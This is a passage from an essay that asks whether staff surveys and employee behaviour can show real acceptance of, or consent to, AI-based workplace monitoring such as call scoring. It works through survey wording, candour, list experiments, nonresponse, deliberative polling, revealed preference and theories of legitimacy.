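Calling the software a "sophisticated statistical model" instead of "artificial intelligence" raised its fairness rating by about a point, from the unfair side of the scale to just past the midpoint. The gap between "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" was also statistically significant. The fairness ratings for the other names did not differ detectably from the rating for "artificial intelligence" in groups of 40 to 48 people. No name brought the software's rating close to the manager's, so a vendor could not overcome the objection to automated evaluation by renaming the software.

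The best name also depended on the task. In a story about assigning maintenance work in a factory, people rated the software about as fair as a manager whatever it was called, and "sophisticated statistical model" scored lowest. When Langer and colleagues measured the fairness of the procedure with seven questions instead of one, the names made no significant difference. They suggest that small effects of wording may cancel out across several questions. That is a good reason to distrust a staff survey with only one question about whether a system is "acceptable".

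Most participants were British, and they judged what happened to a fictional man. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and "artificial intelligence" probably has different associations now, so the ranking of the names may be out of date. The size of the shift matters more than the exact ranking, because an employer names its system before asking anyone about it.

Governments also choose milder wording. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that ran from July to September, asked for views on "workplace monitoring technologies". It acknowledged that people sometimes call these surveillance technologies, but considered "monitoring" more accurate because the tools now do more than observe workers. That is an odd reason, since "monitoring" also suggests observation. The foreword uses "surveillance technologies" when describing an earlier government plan to let unions or elected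 staff representatives negotiate over them. The questionnaire gave everyone the milder term, so the responses cannot show whether the wording affected the answers.

Definitions can also change the answers to factual questions. According to the consultation, estimates of how common such technologies are range from 20% to 85%, partly because definitions differ.

### Why staff may not be candid

An employee may hold back if she thinks her manager could identify her answers. The call handler with eleven years' service may read that the survey is anonymous and then find that it asks for her team, shift and length of service. If nobody else on the evening shift has been there as long, her manager could work out which answers are hers. She has to decide what to write without knowing whether the firm will try. She also has reason to be wary of assurances of anonymity. According to FM magazine's *How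 AI is changing the way companies watch workers*, Barclays described its desk sensors as an anonymous way to measure the use of office space, then reportedly used them to track individual employees.

People also adjust their answers to make a good impression, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. An employee may feel that objecting to an activity logger suggests they have something to hide. The question itself can add to the pressure. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, warns that its own description of AI may have steered respondents towards familiar technologies and implied that concerns about more advanced systems were "unrealistic". A staff survey that opens by explaining how the software will help everyone develop their skills puts similar pressure on people who dislike it.

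Some employees don't voice their concerns. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss.

Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues measured how much caution can distort answers at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They asked some workers directly whether supervisors had harassed them. For other workers, the survey changed a random share of "no" answers to "yes", so that nobody could tell from a "yes" that a particular worker had complained, and the researchers then corrected for the false answers. With this method, reports of physical harassment roughly quadrupled, from about 1.5%. Accusing a supervisor of violence is far riskier than saying you dislike software, so the effect on a monitoring survey would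 probably be smaller. Staff may also exaggerate their objections. An employee who is only mildly annoyed by call scoring might tick "unacceptable" in the hope of stopping it or getting something in return for putting up with it.

### Estimating a hidden view

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without anyone learning who holds it. James Kuklinski and colleagues used one to estimate that 42% of white southerners in the United States would be angry if a black family moved in next door. Many of them might not have admitted this to an interviewer.

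The firm could do the same with the 600 employees who answered its survey. It would split them at random into two groups of 300. One group would see four unrelated features of working life, such as shared desks and the parking rules, and each person would report only how many they found unacceptable. The other group would answer the same question about those four features plus the call-scoring software.

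Suppose the answers in the first group add up to 480, an average of 1.60, and those in the second group add up to 615, an average of 2.05. Because the firm formed the groups at random, they should object to the four shared items about equally often. The extra objections in the second group must therefore be to the software:

2.05 − 1.60 = 0.45

Each person who objects to the software adds one to the total, which gives an estimate that 45% of the group find it unacceptable. Only 30% said so when the firm asked them directly. If both figures are accurate, about 90 of the 600 people were hiding their objection.

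However, the estimate is very imprecise. If the numbers people report typically vary by about one item, the margin of error with groups of this size is about plus or minus 16 points. The true figure could then be anywhere from 29% to 61%. This range barely includes the 30% that staff openly reported, so the firm could not rule out that they had been candid. It would need several thousand employees for a reliable answer. The method also reveals the views of anyone who objects to all five items, so the firm should avoid items that nearly everyone dislikes.

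### The employees who do not answer

These results cover only the 600 people who responded, and acceptance across the whole firm also depends on the 400 who did not. If a share *r* of the workforce responds and a share *a* of respondents accept the system, acceptance in the whole workforce is between *r* × *a* and *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.7, the range is 42% to 82%.

The width of this range always equals the share who did not answer, here 40 points. It would be just as wide in a firm of 100,000 with the same response rate. Pollsters' published margins of error, such as 1.4 points for the Pew survey, do not include this uncertainty because they cover only the random variation in who is sampled.

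The limits are extreme cases, and management can fairly say that the true figure probably lies well inside them. A 2003 study by Steven Rogelberg and colleagues, which examined who had ignored a satisfaction survey and why, gives this some support. A small group had refused on purpose, and they were less satisfied with the organisation behind the survey than respondents were. Most of the others had failed to respond for reasons such as forgetting, and their attitudes were similar to those of respondents. If that pattern held at the firm, acceptance would be somewhat below 70% but well above 42%. But people have a stronger reason to refuse a survey about monitoring than a general satisfaction survey, especially if they suspect that the firm is tracking who clicks on the link.

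The firm can claim that most of its staff accept the system only if more than 80 of the 400 silent employees do. It can estimate this with a small follow-up survey. Suppose an outside researcher picks 50 of the 400 at random and gets an answer from every one, and 20 find the system acceptable. That is 40%, or about 160 of the 400, which brings the total to 580, or 58% of the firm, with a margin of error of about five points either way. Those 50 answers would narrow the possible range from 40 points to about 10, which makes them far more useful than responses from another 50 enthusiasts.

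### Answers without information

People readily give opinions on things they know little about. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans about the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had invented, and 70% chose one of the four opinions he offered.

In the Pew survey, 62% of respondents had heard or read nothing about employers using AI to collect and analyse information on how workers do their jobs. Only 24% were unsure about AI that tracks workers' movements or skipped the question, so at least 38% of the sample gave an opinion on it without having heard of the practice. This is more reasonable than having a view on an imaginary law, because the question described something real that people could picture. But respondents were judging a short phrase, without knowing how accurate the tracking is, who sees the results or how long the firm keeps them.

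People who work under a system may still lack the information they need. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people did production tasks in Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of the two. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but the workers were no less motivated and did not feel less fairly treated. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker emotional reaction to evaluation by AI.

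This fits awkwardly with the story about Chris, whose readers rated AI evaluation as much less fair than a manager's. Those readers were imagining the system, while the Minecraft players experienced it, though only briefly and in a game. A survey before the software arrives might therefore overstate how unfair staff will find it, and a survey afterwards might record contentment among people who do not know that a human manager would have paid them more. The second error is worse for premise 4, because the workers' sincere answers would hide the fact they would most want to know.

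### A day of discussion

One way to find out what informed workers think is deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Participants answer a questionnaire, study and discuss the subject, and then answer the same questionnaire again. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, and Coworker, which helps workers to organise, used this method with workers in March 2024. *What Do Workers Want?* (Scherer, Negrón and Schwartz, 2025) describes the result.

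The organisers first had the polling company YouGov survey 1,800 American workers in non-supervisory jobs to find out which forms of monitoring they thought most needed regulation. YouGov then recruited participants from its standing panel. About 560 completed the first questionnaire and 164 took part online. Another 22, recruited through Coworker's network, met in Atlanta and Kansas City. Participants received briefing materials with equal numbers of arguments for and against each proposal. They then spent seven and a half hours on the subject, in groups of about ten and in sessions where they questioned a workers' advocate, a lawyer who represents employers and an academic. Online participants earned $300 and the others $500. The final questionnaire, completed by 170 people, had them score each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

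| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employers may never track employees' locations | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Employers may track locations whenever employees should be working | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Employers may track employees who are using company devices or equipment | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Employers may check whether someone is on company property, but not their exact location | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Employers may look up a location only over a specific concern, such as safety | 7.0 | 7.3 |
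| Employers must tell employees what data they collect and how | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Employees may see any data collected about them | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| No productivity monitoring that speeds up work at the cost of mental health | 7.5 | 8.2 |

Support fell for a total ban on location tracking and for tracking throughout working hours, although the second drop was not statistically significant. (Scherer and colleagues also give slightly different scores for the second proposal, 6.1 and 5.5, but the fall is similar.) Support rose for rules that set conditions on tracking. Participants thought of workers whose employers have a good reason to know where they are, such as security guards on patrol and drivers in remote areas. They were also firm about data rights, and one argued that an employer who finds it too expensive to show workers their data should not collect it.

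The first answers were also unreliable. The first two proposals contradict each other, so people who support one should oppose the other. Before the discussions, both averaged above the midpoint of 5, and together they came to 12.4 out of 20. If participants had opposed one as much as they supported the other, the total would have been 10. Some were apparently inclined to support whatever they read, a habit that also affects questions asking people to agree or disagree. YouGov has run experiments on that problem and on leading questions. After the discussions, the total was 11.2, which is closer to consistent.

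Giving workers better information about location tracking would have partly disappointed both an employer hoping to win them over and a union hoping to turn them against monitoring. The result is more awkward for the employer, whose survey usually doesn't let workers attach conditions to their answers. If workers want company vans tracked but not people who are off duty, they have to answer a yes-or-no question about tracking with a view they don't hold.

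The poll's sample has several weaknesses. Only 29% of the YouGov panel members who completed the first questionnaire took part, and people willing to spend a day on workplace surveillance, even for pay, may care about it more than most. Participants were more likely than American workers overall to have a degree (49% against 39%) and to be black (31% against 13%). Twice as many had voted for Joe Biden as for Donald Trump. Twenty-two participants came from the network of Coworker, an organisation that promotes workplace petitions.

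Scherer and colleagues do not report a control group that answered twice without any discussion, so some of the changes may come simply from repeating the questions. Questions on subjects that participants did not discuss offer a rough check. Support for banning the monitoring of off-duty communications, which they did not discuss, rose by 0.2 points, while support for banning off-duty location tracking, which they did discuss, rose by 0.5. This suggests that the discussion had some effect, but that part of the change might have happened anyway.

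After the discussions, participants were more likely to say that their employer cared what they thought, and less likely to report having no say in what it did. This is puzzling because their employers had done nothing in the meantime. Scherer and colleagues interpret the change as growing confidence, which is plausible, but it also means that a pleasant day among attentive strangers can improve what people report about their own workplace. An employer could therefore get better survey results by running cheerful workshops beforehand, without changing anything about the system.

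The people who write the briefing also have some influence on the considered opinion. The organisers showed drafts of their proposals to lawyers for employers as well as to workers' advocates, which is more than most employers would do. But their briefing still told participants that workers who know they are being monitored are 7% to 46% more productive, a figure from a website that compiles statistics. An employer writing its own briefing would also have to choose among such claims, and would have a stake in the outcome.

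Defenders of deliberative polls can rightly reply that all opinion depends on what people happen to have heard, and that hearing both sides for a day is better than hearing only the vendor's. The second set of scores is therefore a better guide to what workers think than the first. But participants were rating rules that a legislature might adopt, and they gave no employer permission to do anything. If the firm of 1,000 gave its call handlers a paid day with the same materials, it would learn much more about the conditions they would set, but it would still have to decide whether to accept them.

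## What workers say and what they do

An employer that doubts its survey can introduce the software and watch how staff behave. If nearly everyone keeps working normally, management may conclude that the favourable answers were sincere and that the objections were not very serious. That conclusion depends on how closely people's actions follow their stated views, and on whether going along with a system can show consent to it.

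### Intentions and actions

Psychologists test whether intentions cause behaviour by strengthening the intentions of a randomly chosen group and comparing what that group then does with what everyone else does. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 such experiments. They measured each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. On average, the experiments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. The typical treated participant had stronger intentions than about 75% of the comparison group, and did more of the intended behaviour than about 64%.

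Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, review later work with similar results. In 11 experiments on exercise, intentions changed by 0.45 and exercise by 0.15. In 25 experiments on exercise or diet, intentions changed by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41. Intentions do affect what people do, but behaviour changed only a third to two-thirds as much as intentions did.

A staff survey on acceptance usually measures an attitude, which is a weaker predictor of behaviour than an intention. Across several hundred studies, Conner and Norman report average correlations with later behaviour of 0.42 for intentions and 0.30 for attitudes. This means that intentions account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour and attitudes for about 9%. Those attitudes were about people's own behaviour, such as recycling, so an opinion about software that a manager operates probably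 predicts even less of what workers do.

In 1998 Sheena Orbell and Paschal Sheeran compared people's intentions with their behavior and found that most of the mismatch came from people who meant to act and didn't. Sheeran and Webb later estimated that people carry out their intentions about half the time. At that rate, about 22% of Qualtrics respondents would opt in to passive listening, compared with the 43% who said they probably or definitely would. The real figure might be higher, because signing a form takes less effort than taking up exercise.

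Intentions predict behaviour best when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people with unstable ones. Intentions also predict behaviour less well for difficult actions and for people in deprived circumstances, who may lack the time or money to do what they intend. If a firm installs call scoring and hardly anyone quits, threats to leave like those in the ExpressVPN survey may have been idle, or the workers who made them may have been unable to afford to quit.

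### The privacy paradox

People also object to things and then go along with them. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar businesses, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of those that replied said no. The people who answered the letters may not have been the ones at the front desk. Still, refusing a category of people on paper is different from refusing two polite customers in person.

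People say they care about privacy but give their data away for very little, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, tested it while thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were being offered a digital wallet. Offering some students a free pizza for their friends' email addresses sharply reduced the share who protected those addresses. The random order in which the wallets were listed also affected which one students chose, often against their stated views on privacy. Giving them more information about the privacy trade-offs did not make their choices more consistent.

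The pizza result shows how readily people give up somebody else's privacy, since the email addresses belonged to the students' friends. It doesn't show that staff who complain about activity logging don't mind it very much, as an employer could argue. An employer who treats one worker's yes as binding on her colleagues has a similar problem. The wallet result is harder to dismiss, because there the students were choosing for themselves. But if the order of a list can change what people choose, their choices are no more reliable a record of what they want than their survey answers, which change with the wording.

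The experiment also casts doubt on replacing the survey with a well-drafted consent form. Athey and colleagues conclude that giving people notice and a choice is unlikely to protect them. A call handler may read and understand the whole form and still sign something she disagrees with because the "agree" button comes first.

### What workers would want to be paid

The most direct way to learn whether workers accept monitoring is to let them decline it and count how many do. Few employers allow this. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which three-quarters of American firms said they collected data on their workers through monitoring tools. Of those firms, 90% said workers could not opt out. So only about 7 or 8 in every 100 American firms both collect such data and let workers refuse.

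Researchers have therefore offered people jobs with and without monitoring to see how much extra pay they would need to accept monitoring. *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* reports experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Workers on Mechanical Turk needed an extra $1.80 an hour, or 37.5% of their average hourly wage, and workers on Prolific needed $1.60, or 28.6%. These are large shares of low wages, which the percentages imply averaged about $4.80 and $5.60 an hour.

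The more information the monitoring collected, the less willing people were to accept it. Explaining the policy made them more willing only if the monitoring was light. Letting them remove sensitive information did not significantly reduce their concerns about intensive monitoring. An explanation may well make people more willing to accept light monitoring, as many doubtful respondents told Qualtrics it would, but the platform experiments suggest that it would do little to make them accept intensive monitoring.

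Lewis (2023), in *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work*, asked people who had used an employment centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts, to make nine choices between pairs of hypothetical jobs. The jobs differed in pay and five other features, including whether the employer used extensive digital surveillance or only a basic weekly check on productivity. Someone who chooses a job with the weekly check at $19 an hour over an otherwise identical job with extensive surveillance at $20 values avoiding that surveillance at a dollar an hour or more. On average, respondents disliked extensive surveillance as much as a 16% pay cut, which is $3.20 an hour on a $20 wage. They valued the option of remote work at 13% of pay.

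Some pairs of jobs were identical except for pay, and 85% of respondents chose the better-paid one. Someone choosing at random would do so half the time, so up to 30% of respondents may not have been paying attention. Lewis found that adjusting for inattention made the estimates slightly larger. The sample is a bigger worry. The centre emailed nearly 85,000 people and offered a raffle for a $50 gift card, and those who responded were older and more often female than the state's population.

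Workers accept or refuse a real job as a package. Woźniak-Jęchorek, d'Urso and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding employee trade-offs in remote work*, had 627 full-time American workers choose between job offers that varied in pay, monitoring, remote days and several other features. Pay and remote days mattered most, and people judged the rest of an offer in relation to them. Someone may therefore take a monitored job because it lets her work from home, and barely think about the monitoring. Her choice does not show that she would agree to the monitoring if the firm asked about it separately.

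By contrast, a July 2026 experiment found that AI monitoring hardly changed the wage people considered fair. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) showed 2,172 Dutch adults a description of a workplace introducing a safety system, with human supervisors, AI or both watching for hazards, depending on the version. Participants thought AI monitoring would work as well as human supervisors but would respect workers' privacy and dignity less. They still expected workers monitored only by AI to be less satisfied, by 0.15 standard deviations, and to find their jobs less meaningful, by 0.11. Adding human supervisors to the AI barely helped.

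Several differences could explain why surveillance cost 16% of pay in Massachusetts and almost nothing in the Netherlands. The Dutch system was for safety, which people tend to accept more readily. The Dutch respondents judged a fair wage for other people, and each saw only one version of the workplace, while Lewis showed people two jobs side by side and asked which they would take. People who think a system offends workers' dignity may also think a pay rise wouldn't fix that. If so, a wage premium is a poor measure of that objection, and a low one doesn't show that people are content.

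Even an accurate price for a worker's data can leave out the harm its sale does to colleagues. If a firm needs recordings from only one of two equally skilled call handlers to train an AI to do their work, neither can hold out for much money, because once one sells, the other's recordings are worth nothing. The AI then weakens both in the next pay round by giving the firm an alternative to employing them. In a survey by Cullen and colleagues, 70% of those asked favoured a right for workers to own and sell their own data. In the researchers' economic model, workers who each sell their own data can end up worse off than if the AI did not exist, though they do better when they sell it as a group.

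### How people behave around AI

Much AI use at work is voluntary. For *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026), Arntz, Baum and colleagues surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in Germany between July and December 2024. Of these, 64% used AI tools at work at least occasionally, and about 20% used them often or always. Only around a third of AI users said their employer had introduced their main tool. The others had started using theirs on their own initiative, perhaps without the employer knowing.

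These employees certainly accept some AI, but mostly AI that they operate themselves. More than 80% of users had text tools such as ChatGPT or the translator DeepL, and an employee who dislikes DeepL can close the window. AI oversight was rare by comparison. Just 3.3% said AI regularly assigned their tasks, 2.5% said it regularly determined their working hours and 0.9% said it evaluated their performance. (Eurofound's figures are much higher because they count any computer program.)

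Employees whose employer had introduced their main AI tool were three to seven percentage points more likely to report AI supervision than those who had found their own. When Arntz and colleagues compared employees within the same workplace, they could no longer detect this difference. Whether AI supervised someone seems to have depended on where they worked, not on which tools they liked. An employer therefore can't cite the popularity of chatbots as evidence that staff accept call scoring. The 64% may be a little high, because only one in ten of the people sampled took part, and the researchers adjusted for age, skill and firm size but could not adjust for interest in AI.

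If most workers welcomed monitoring, or bitterly resented it, their feelings might show in how they work. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 70 samples. The researchers had predicted that monitoring would go with better performance, the usual reason for installing it, but the correlation was −0.01. Monitored people were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11). They also did slightly more counterproductive work behaviour (0.09), such as wasting the employer's resources or working less than agreed. A larger 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, covering 94 samples and about 23,000 people, also found more stress and no evidence of better performance, although workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was transparent and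 less invasive.

These effects are small. If half of employees were monitored, a correlation of −0.10 would mean that a randomly chosen unmonitored employee was more satisfied than a randomly chosen monitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. This counts against the view that monitoring ruins most jobs, but it may understate the harm because many of the studies took place in laboratories. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is very different from working in a call centre for years. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects on satisfaction and stress. The link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour could arise because monitoring provokes misbehaviour or because firms install monitoring where staff already misbehave.

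The performance result also matters for informed consent. Scherer and colleagues cite both meta-analyses, yet they told participants in their deliberative poll that monitoring makes people more productive. Participants were therefore weighing the loss of privacy against a benefit that the pooled research does not support.

Workers may also cooperate because they don't know what the monitoring is for. Cullen and colleagues showed 1,039 employed Americans one of two videos about what AI can do at work. Only one explained that firms can train such AI on data from monitoring their staff. People who saw that version were more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring, evade it or document less of their work. These are only stated intentions, but another question came closer to a real decision. Many participants earned money by answering surveys, so the researchers asked if they could use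 their answers to train an AI that would answer surveys in their place. Those who had learned about the use of monitoring data were less willing to agree.

### Four combinations of words and conduct

At the hypothetical firm of 1,000, the software has now been running for six months. If an employee ticked "acceptable" and has worked normally ever since, her answer and her conduct agree, which is fairly good evidence that she doesn't mind the system. It is much weaker evidence that she has given permission, because the software scores her calls whether or not she cooperates. Her conduct would be better evidence of permission if the system needed her help. For example, if the firm offered an optional weekly review of her calls by the software, and she kept booking it without any pressure, she would be consenting to those reviews.

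Another employee who ticked "acceptable" now tries to avoid the system. She may never have answered candidly. She may have learned since that the software marks her down for silence on calls. Or she may have accepted scoring as a training aid and changed her behaviour when managers began using the scores to decide whom to dismiss, in which case she has been consistent and the firm has gone beyond what she accepted. But resistance alone does not prove that somebody never consented, since a salesman can agree to checks on his expenses and later falsify them.

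Most of the 180 people who ticked "unacceptable" probably still answer the phones and meet their targets. Management may see this as the privacy paradox and decide that they were exaggerating. Some may have been, but they were also following instructions, which they would do even if they hated the system. They never formally refused anything, but that doesn't mean they consented. Their answers are a better guide to what they think than their conduct is, because answering anonymously carried little risk and acting differently could have got them fired.

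An employee who resigns over the system gives the clearest refusal, since she gives up her pay to avoid it. Her resignation also raises the acceptance rate in the firm's next survey. Suppose all 1,000 employees answer the first survey, and 700 accept the system while 300 object. A hundred of the objectors leave, and the firm replaces them with recruits who learned about call scoring at the interview and don't mind it. The next survey shows 80% acceptance, up from 70%, although nobody has changed their mind. Management can fairly say that the new workforce is more content and that the recruits had a real choice, but the system hasn't won anybody over, and 200 employees still object to it.

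### Does staying reveal acceptance?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. A shopper who buys apples when pears cost the same shows that she prefers apples, or at least likes them as much. By the same argument, an employee who could have quit but stayed prefers the monitored job to leaving, and has therefore accepted monitoring.

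The economist Amartya Sen criticized this reasoning in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). If "she prefers it" means only "she chose it", then everyone always prefers what they do, including the man who hands a robber his wallet. If it means that she likes the option or thinks it best, then her choice is only one piece of evidence, and other evidence can outweigh it. The employer's argument switches between these meanings. It shows that staff prefer their jobs in the first sense, since they stayed, and then concludes that they accept monitoring in the second sense.

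Sen also pointed out that people sometimes act out of what he called commitment, choosing what they believe is worse for them. A call handler might stay in her job because her colleagues would otherwise have to cover her shifts. Her staying would show her loyalty to them, but not what she thinks of the software. In later work, Sen compared someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both eat the same amount, but the person who is fasting could have eaten. Likewise, two call handlers may use the same software when only one of them had the chance to work without it.

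Staying in a monitored job also doesn't show whether an employee would prefer the same job without monitoring, because nobody offered her that option. The pay experiments avoid this problem by presenting a monitored job alongside an unmonitored one.

On Mechanical Turk, the fact that workers stay can be a misleading sign of acceptance. Suppose that monitoring without extra pay is as bad for these workers as a 37.5% pay cut. At the labor supply elasticity of about 0.1 that Dube and colleagues estimated, a client who imposed it would lose only about 4% of the work. The other 96% would look like acceptance, even though the workers doing it would have wanted over a third more pay if asked.

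### Preferences that adapt, and resignation

Staff may become more favourable to a system after living with it for a year, perhaps because they discovered that they were wrong to worry. The philosopher Jon Elster described another possibility in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive because they change to fit what is available, through a process that the person neither controls nor notices. He thought we should be wary of judging an arrangement by how well it satisfies preferences that it produced.

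Elster distinguished adaptation from learning by whether people go back to their old view when a lost option returns. Those who have merely adapted do, and those who have learned from experience don't. The firm could test this by letting call handlers choose, for three months, between the software and a supervisor who listens to a few calls. Handlers who had come to value the software's feedback would keep it. Because the order of a list swayed the students with the digital wallets, the firm should require everyone to choose, with neither option preselected.

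Other workers have given up on getting what they still want. In 2019, the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow called this "digital resignation", describing people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They had measured it with Michael Hennessy in a 2015 survey of American internet users, in which 84% said they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, 65% said they had come to accept that they had little control, and 58% said both.

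If asked simply whether they accept data collection, most people in the last group would have no way to say which kind of acceptance they mean. Draper and Turow argued that companies encourage resignation through jargon, misleading names, and reassurance in place of control. They were writing about consumers, who can at least delete an app. An employer could check for resignation by copying the 2015 survey and asking staff both whether they want a say over the software and whether they expect to get one.

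### The risk of never believing workers

Someone who combines all these doubts can dismiss any sign that a worker accepts monitoring. If she says she accepts it, the question was leading; if she cooperates, she had no choice; if she stays, she couldn't afford to leave; and if she seems happy, she has adapted. No worker could then prove that she accepts the system, so the theory behind the doubts could not be shown to be wrong. Critics also tend to apply these doubts only to acceptance, and seldom ask whether a worker who objects to call scoring has picked up the view from her colleagues.

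The philosopher Uma Narayan made a related complaint in 2002, that Western writers treat women in other cultures either as prisoners, who comply only because they are forced to, or as dupes, who have accepted the values that hold them back. The women she described, who wore the veil in a religious community in Delhi, were neither. They disliked some things about veiling and valued others, and though they were under real pressure, they still made choices that deserved respect. Many call handlers are probably in a similar position. A handler may resent the idle-time log but also need the job and appreciate having a record when a customer lies about her.

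Narayan's point is strongest against careless uses of Elster. Calling a particular worker's preference adaptive is a claim about her mind, and it needs evidence about her, such as a change of view once she has an alternative. Without that evidence, an employer or a researcher should believe a worker who says she doesn't mind the software. Sen's criticism concerns what outsiders can infer from her staying in the job, so it doesn't require doubting anyone's word. Believing her also doesn't settle whether she, or a colleague who objected, gave permission.

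If the firm lets every call handler choose between the software and a supervisor without penalty, it should take their answers at face value, even if a privacy campaigner finds some of the handlers' reasons foolish.

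## What can make monitoring legitimate without each person's consent

Some systems, such as fraud detection, cannot be optional. If management appeals to consent to justify imposing one on all 1,000 employees, it needs premise 5, that the consent holds for everyone in the workplace. Even if all 420 employees who ticked "acceptable" consented freely and with full information, the firm has to explain what gave those employees the right to consent for the 180 who said no and the 400 who said nothing.

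### Outvoting people

The 420 outnumber the 180, but people don't usually lose their rights by being outnumbered. If 70 of 100 train passengers are happy for the conductor to read their messages, he still has no right to read the other 30 passengers' messages. Locke thought a majority could bind a minority only because everyone had first agreed to form a single community and accept its majority decisions. Neither the passengers nor the firm's staff ever agreed to anything like that.

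All 1,000 employees signed an employment contract, including those who objected and those who ignored the survey, so the contract gives management a better argument than the survey does. González-Ricoy (2021) explains in *Little Republics* that such contracts are deliberately incomplete. Nobody can foresee every task, so the contract gives the employer authority to fill the gaps. On this view, the call handler authorised call scoring eleven years ago, when she agreed to follow her managers' instructions.

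That authority has limits. A contract to answer phones lets the firm change her shifts but does not entitle it to one of her kidneys, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it covers software that grades every call. The survey results don't affect the answer, because she agreed to take instructions from managers, not to be bound by her colleagues' opinions. The firm's contractual right to score her calls is the same whether 10% or 90% of them support it.

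A survey differs from both a ballot and an elected representative's mandate in ways that matter to people on the losing side. An employer might still describe its survey as a kind of vote, because votes can bind the people who lose them.

| | Staff survey | Ballot | Representative's mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | Often vague, such as whether "the system" is acceptable | A specific proposal, published beforehand | Staff choose a person, and particular proposals come later |
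| Known consequence | Management decides what to do with the answers | The result settles whether the system goes ahead | Staff know that she can agree or object on their behalf |
| Equal vote | Management decides whom to ask and how much the answers count | One vote each | One vote each when electing her |
| Chance to argue | Usually none | A campaign before the vote | Staff can lobby her, and she can argue with management |
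| Accountability afterwards | Nobody answers to staff for the result | Staff can reverse the decision only if they can call another ballot | Staff can vote her out |

Suppose the firm had held a binding ballot under rules that staff had accepted, with the same result of 420 in favour, 180 against and 400 not voting. The 180 would have had a chance to persuade the others, and if 121 of the 420 had voted against instead, the firm would have dropped the software. The 400 would have known that they were leaving the decision to those who voted. Both groups would have better reasons to put up with the result than the survey gives them.

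A ballot can still be unfair if it includes the wrong people. At a firm where only 200 of 1,000 employees take calls, all 200 might vote against call scoring and lose 600 to 400 because most of their colleagues, whom it wouldn't affect, voted for it. A representative can deal with this better because she can demand changes for the people most affected, while a ballot offers only yes or no. But she might accept call scoring in exchange for a pay rise that mostly benefits others. Staff would have to judge her on the whole deal at the next election.

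### Three meanings of legitimacy

Calling monitoring "legitimate" can mean that workers believe it is rightful, that they have authorised it, or that good reasons justify it. The first meaning comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who analysed the legitimacy of power in terms of people's belief in it. Many social scientists still use the word this way because they want to know why people obey.

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, separates justification from legitimacy. To justify a state is to show that having one is morally acceptable and better than the alternatives. Following Locke, Simmons uses "legitimacy" only for a state's right to impose duties on particular people and make them comply, which it gets from its dealings with each of them. Similarly, a business can be efficient, generous and useful to its customers without having any right to make someone else a customer.

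Monitoring can have one of these three kinds of legitimacy without another. Staff might trust software whose scores are too random to justify its use. Drivers might hate a device whose use is justified because it prevents crashes. A recruit might freely authorise call scoring at her interview and later resent it.

Simmons also points out that a state can be legitimate for some of its subjects but not for others, depending on its relations with each. If the 420 really consented, the firm's system is legitimate in this sense for them but not for the other 580.

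A survey can measure whether people believe monitoring is legitimate, in Weber's sense, if it asks whether those in charge have a right to do it. Zety's question about whether employers had the right to monitor came closer to this than the usual question about comfort. A survey can also help in judging whether a system is justified, by showing how it burdens people. It cannot authorise anything by itself, because it only reports attitudes.

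Simmons has two objections to defining legitimacy by belief. First, calling a state legitimate should be a claim about the state's rights, but on Weber's account it is mainly a claim about its subjects' feelings. Second, a government could then make itself legitimate by indoctrinating people, and many people in history have come to believe in the rights of rulers who simply had overwhelming power over them. Cheerful workshops before a staff survey would shape employees' beliefs in the same way, on a smaller scale.

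A conference paper, *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, argues instead that attitudes can give a state the right to rule. It borrows the political scientist David Easton's distinction between specific support, for particular policies and their benefits, and diffuse support, for the underlying system of government. The paper argues that if someone affirms the system because she thinks it is just, she has given the state permission to rule her, since ruling is what states do and she can't coherently endorse a state while rejecting its authority. It answers Simmons's worry about indoctrination by saying that affirmation, like consent, doesn't count if it is obtained by trickery or pressure.

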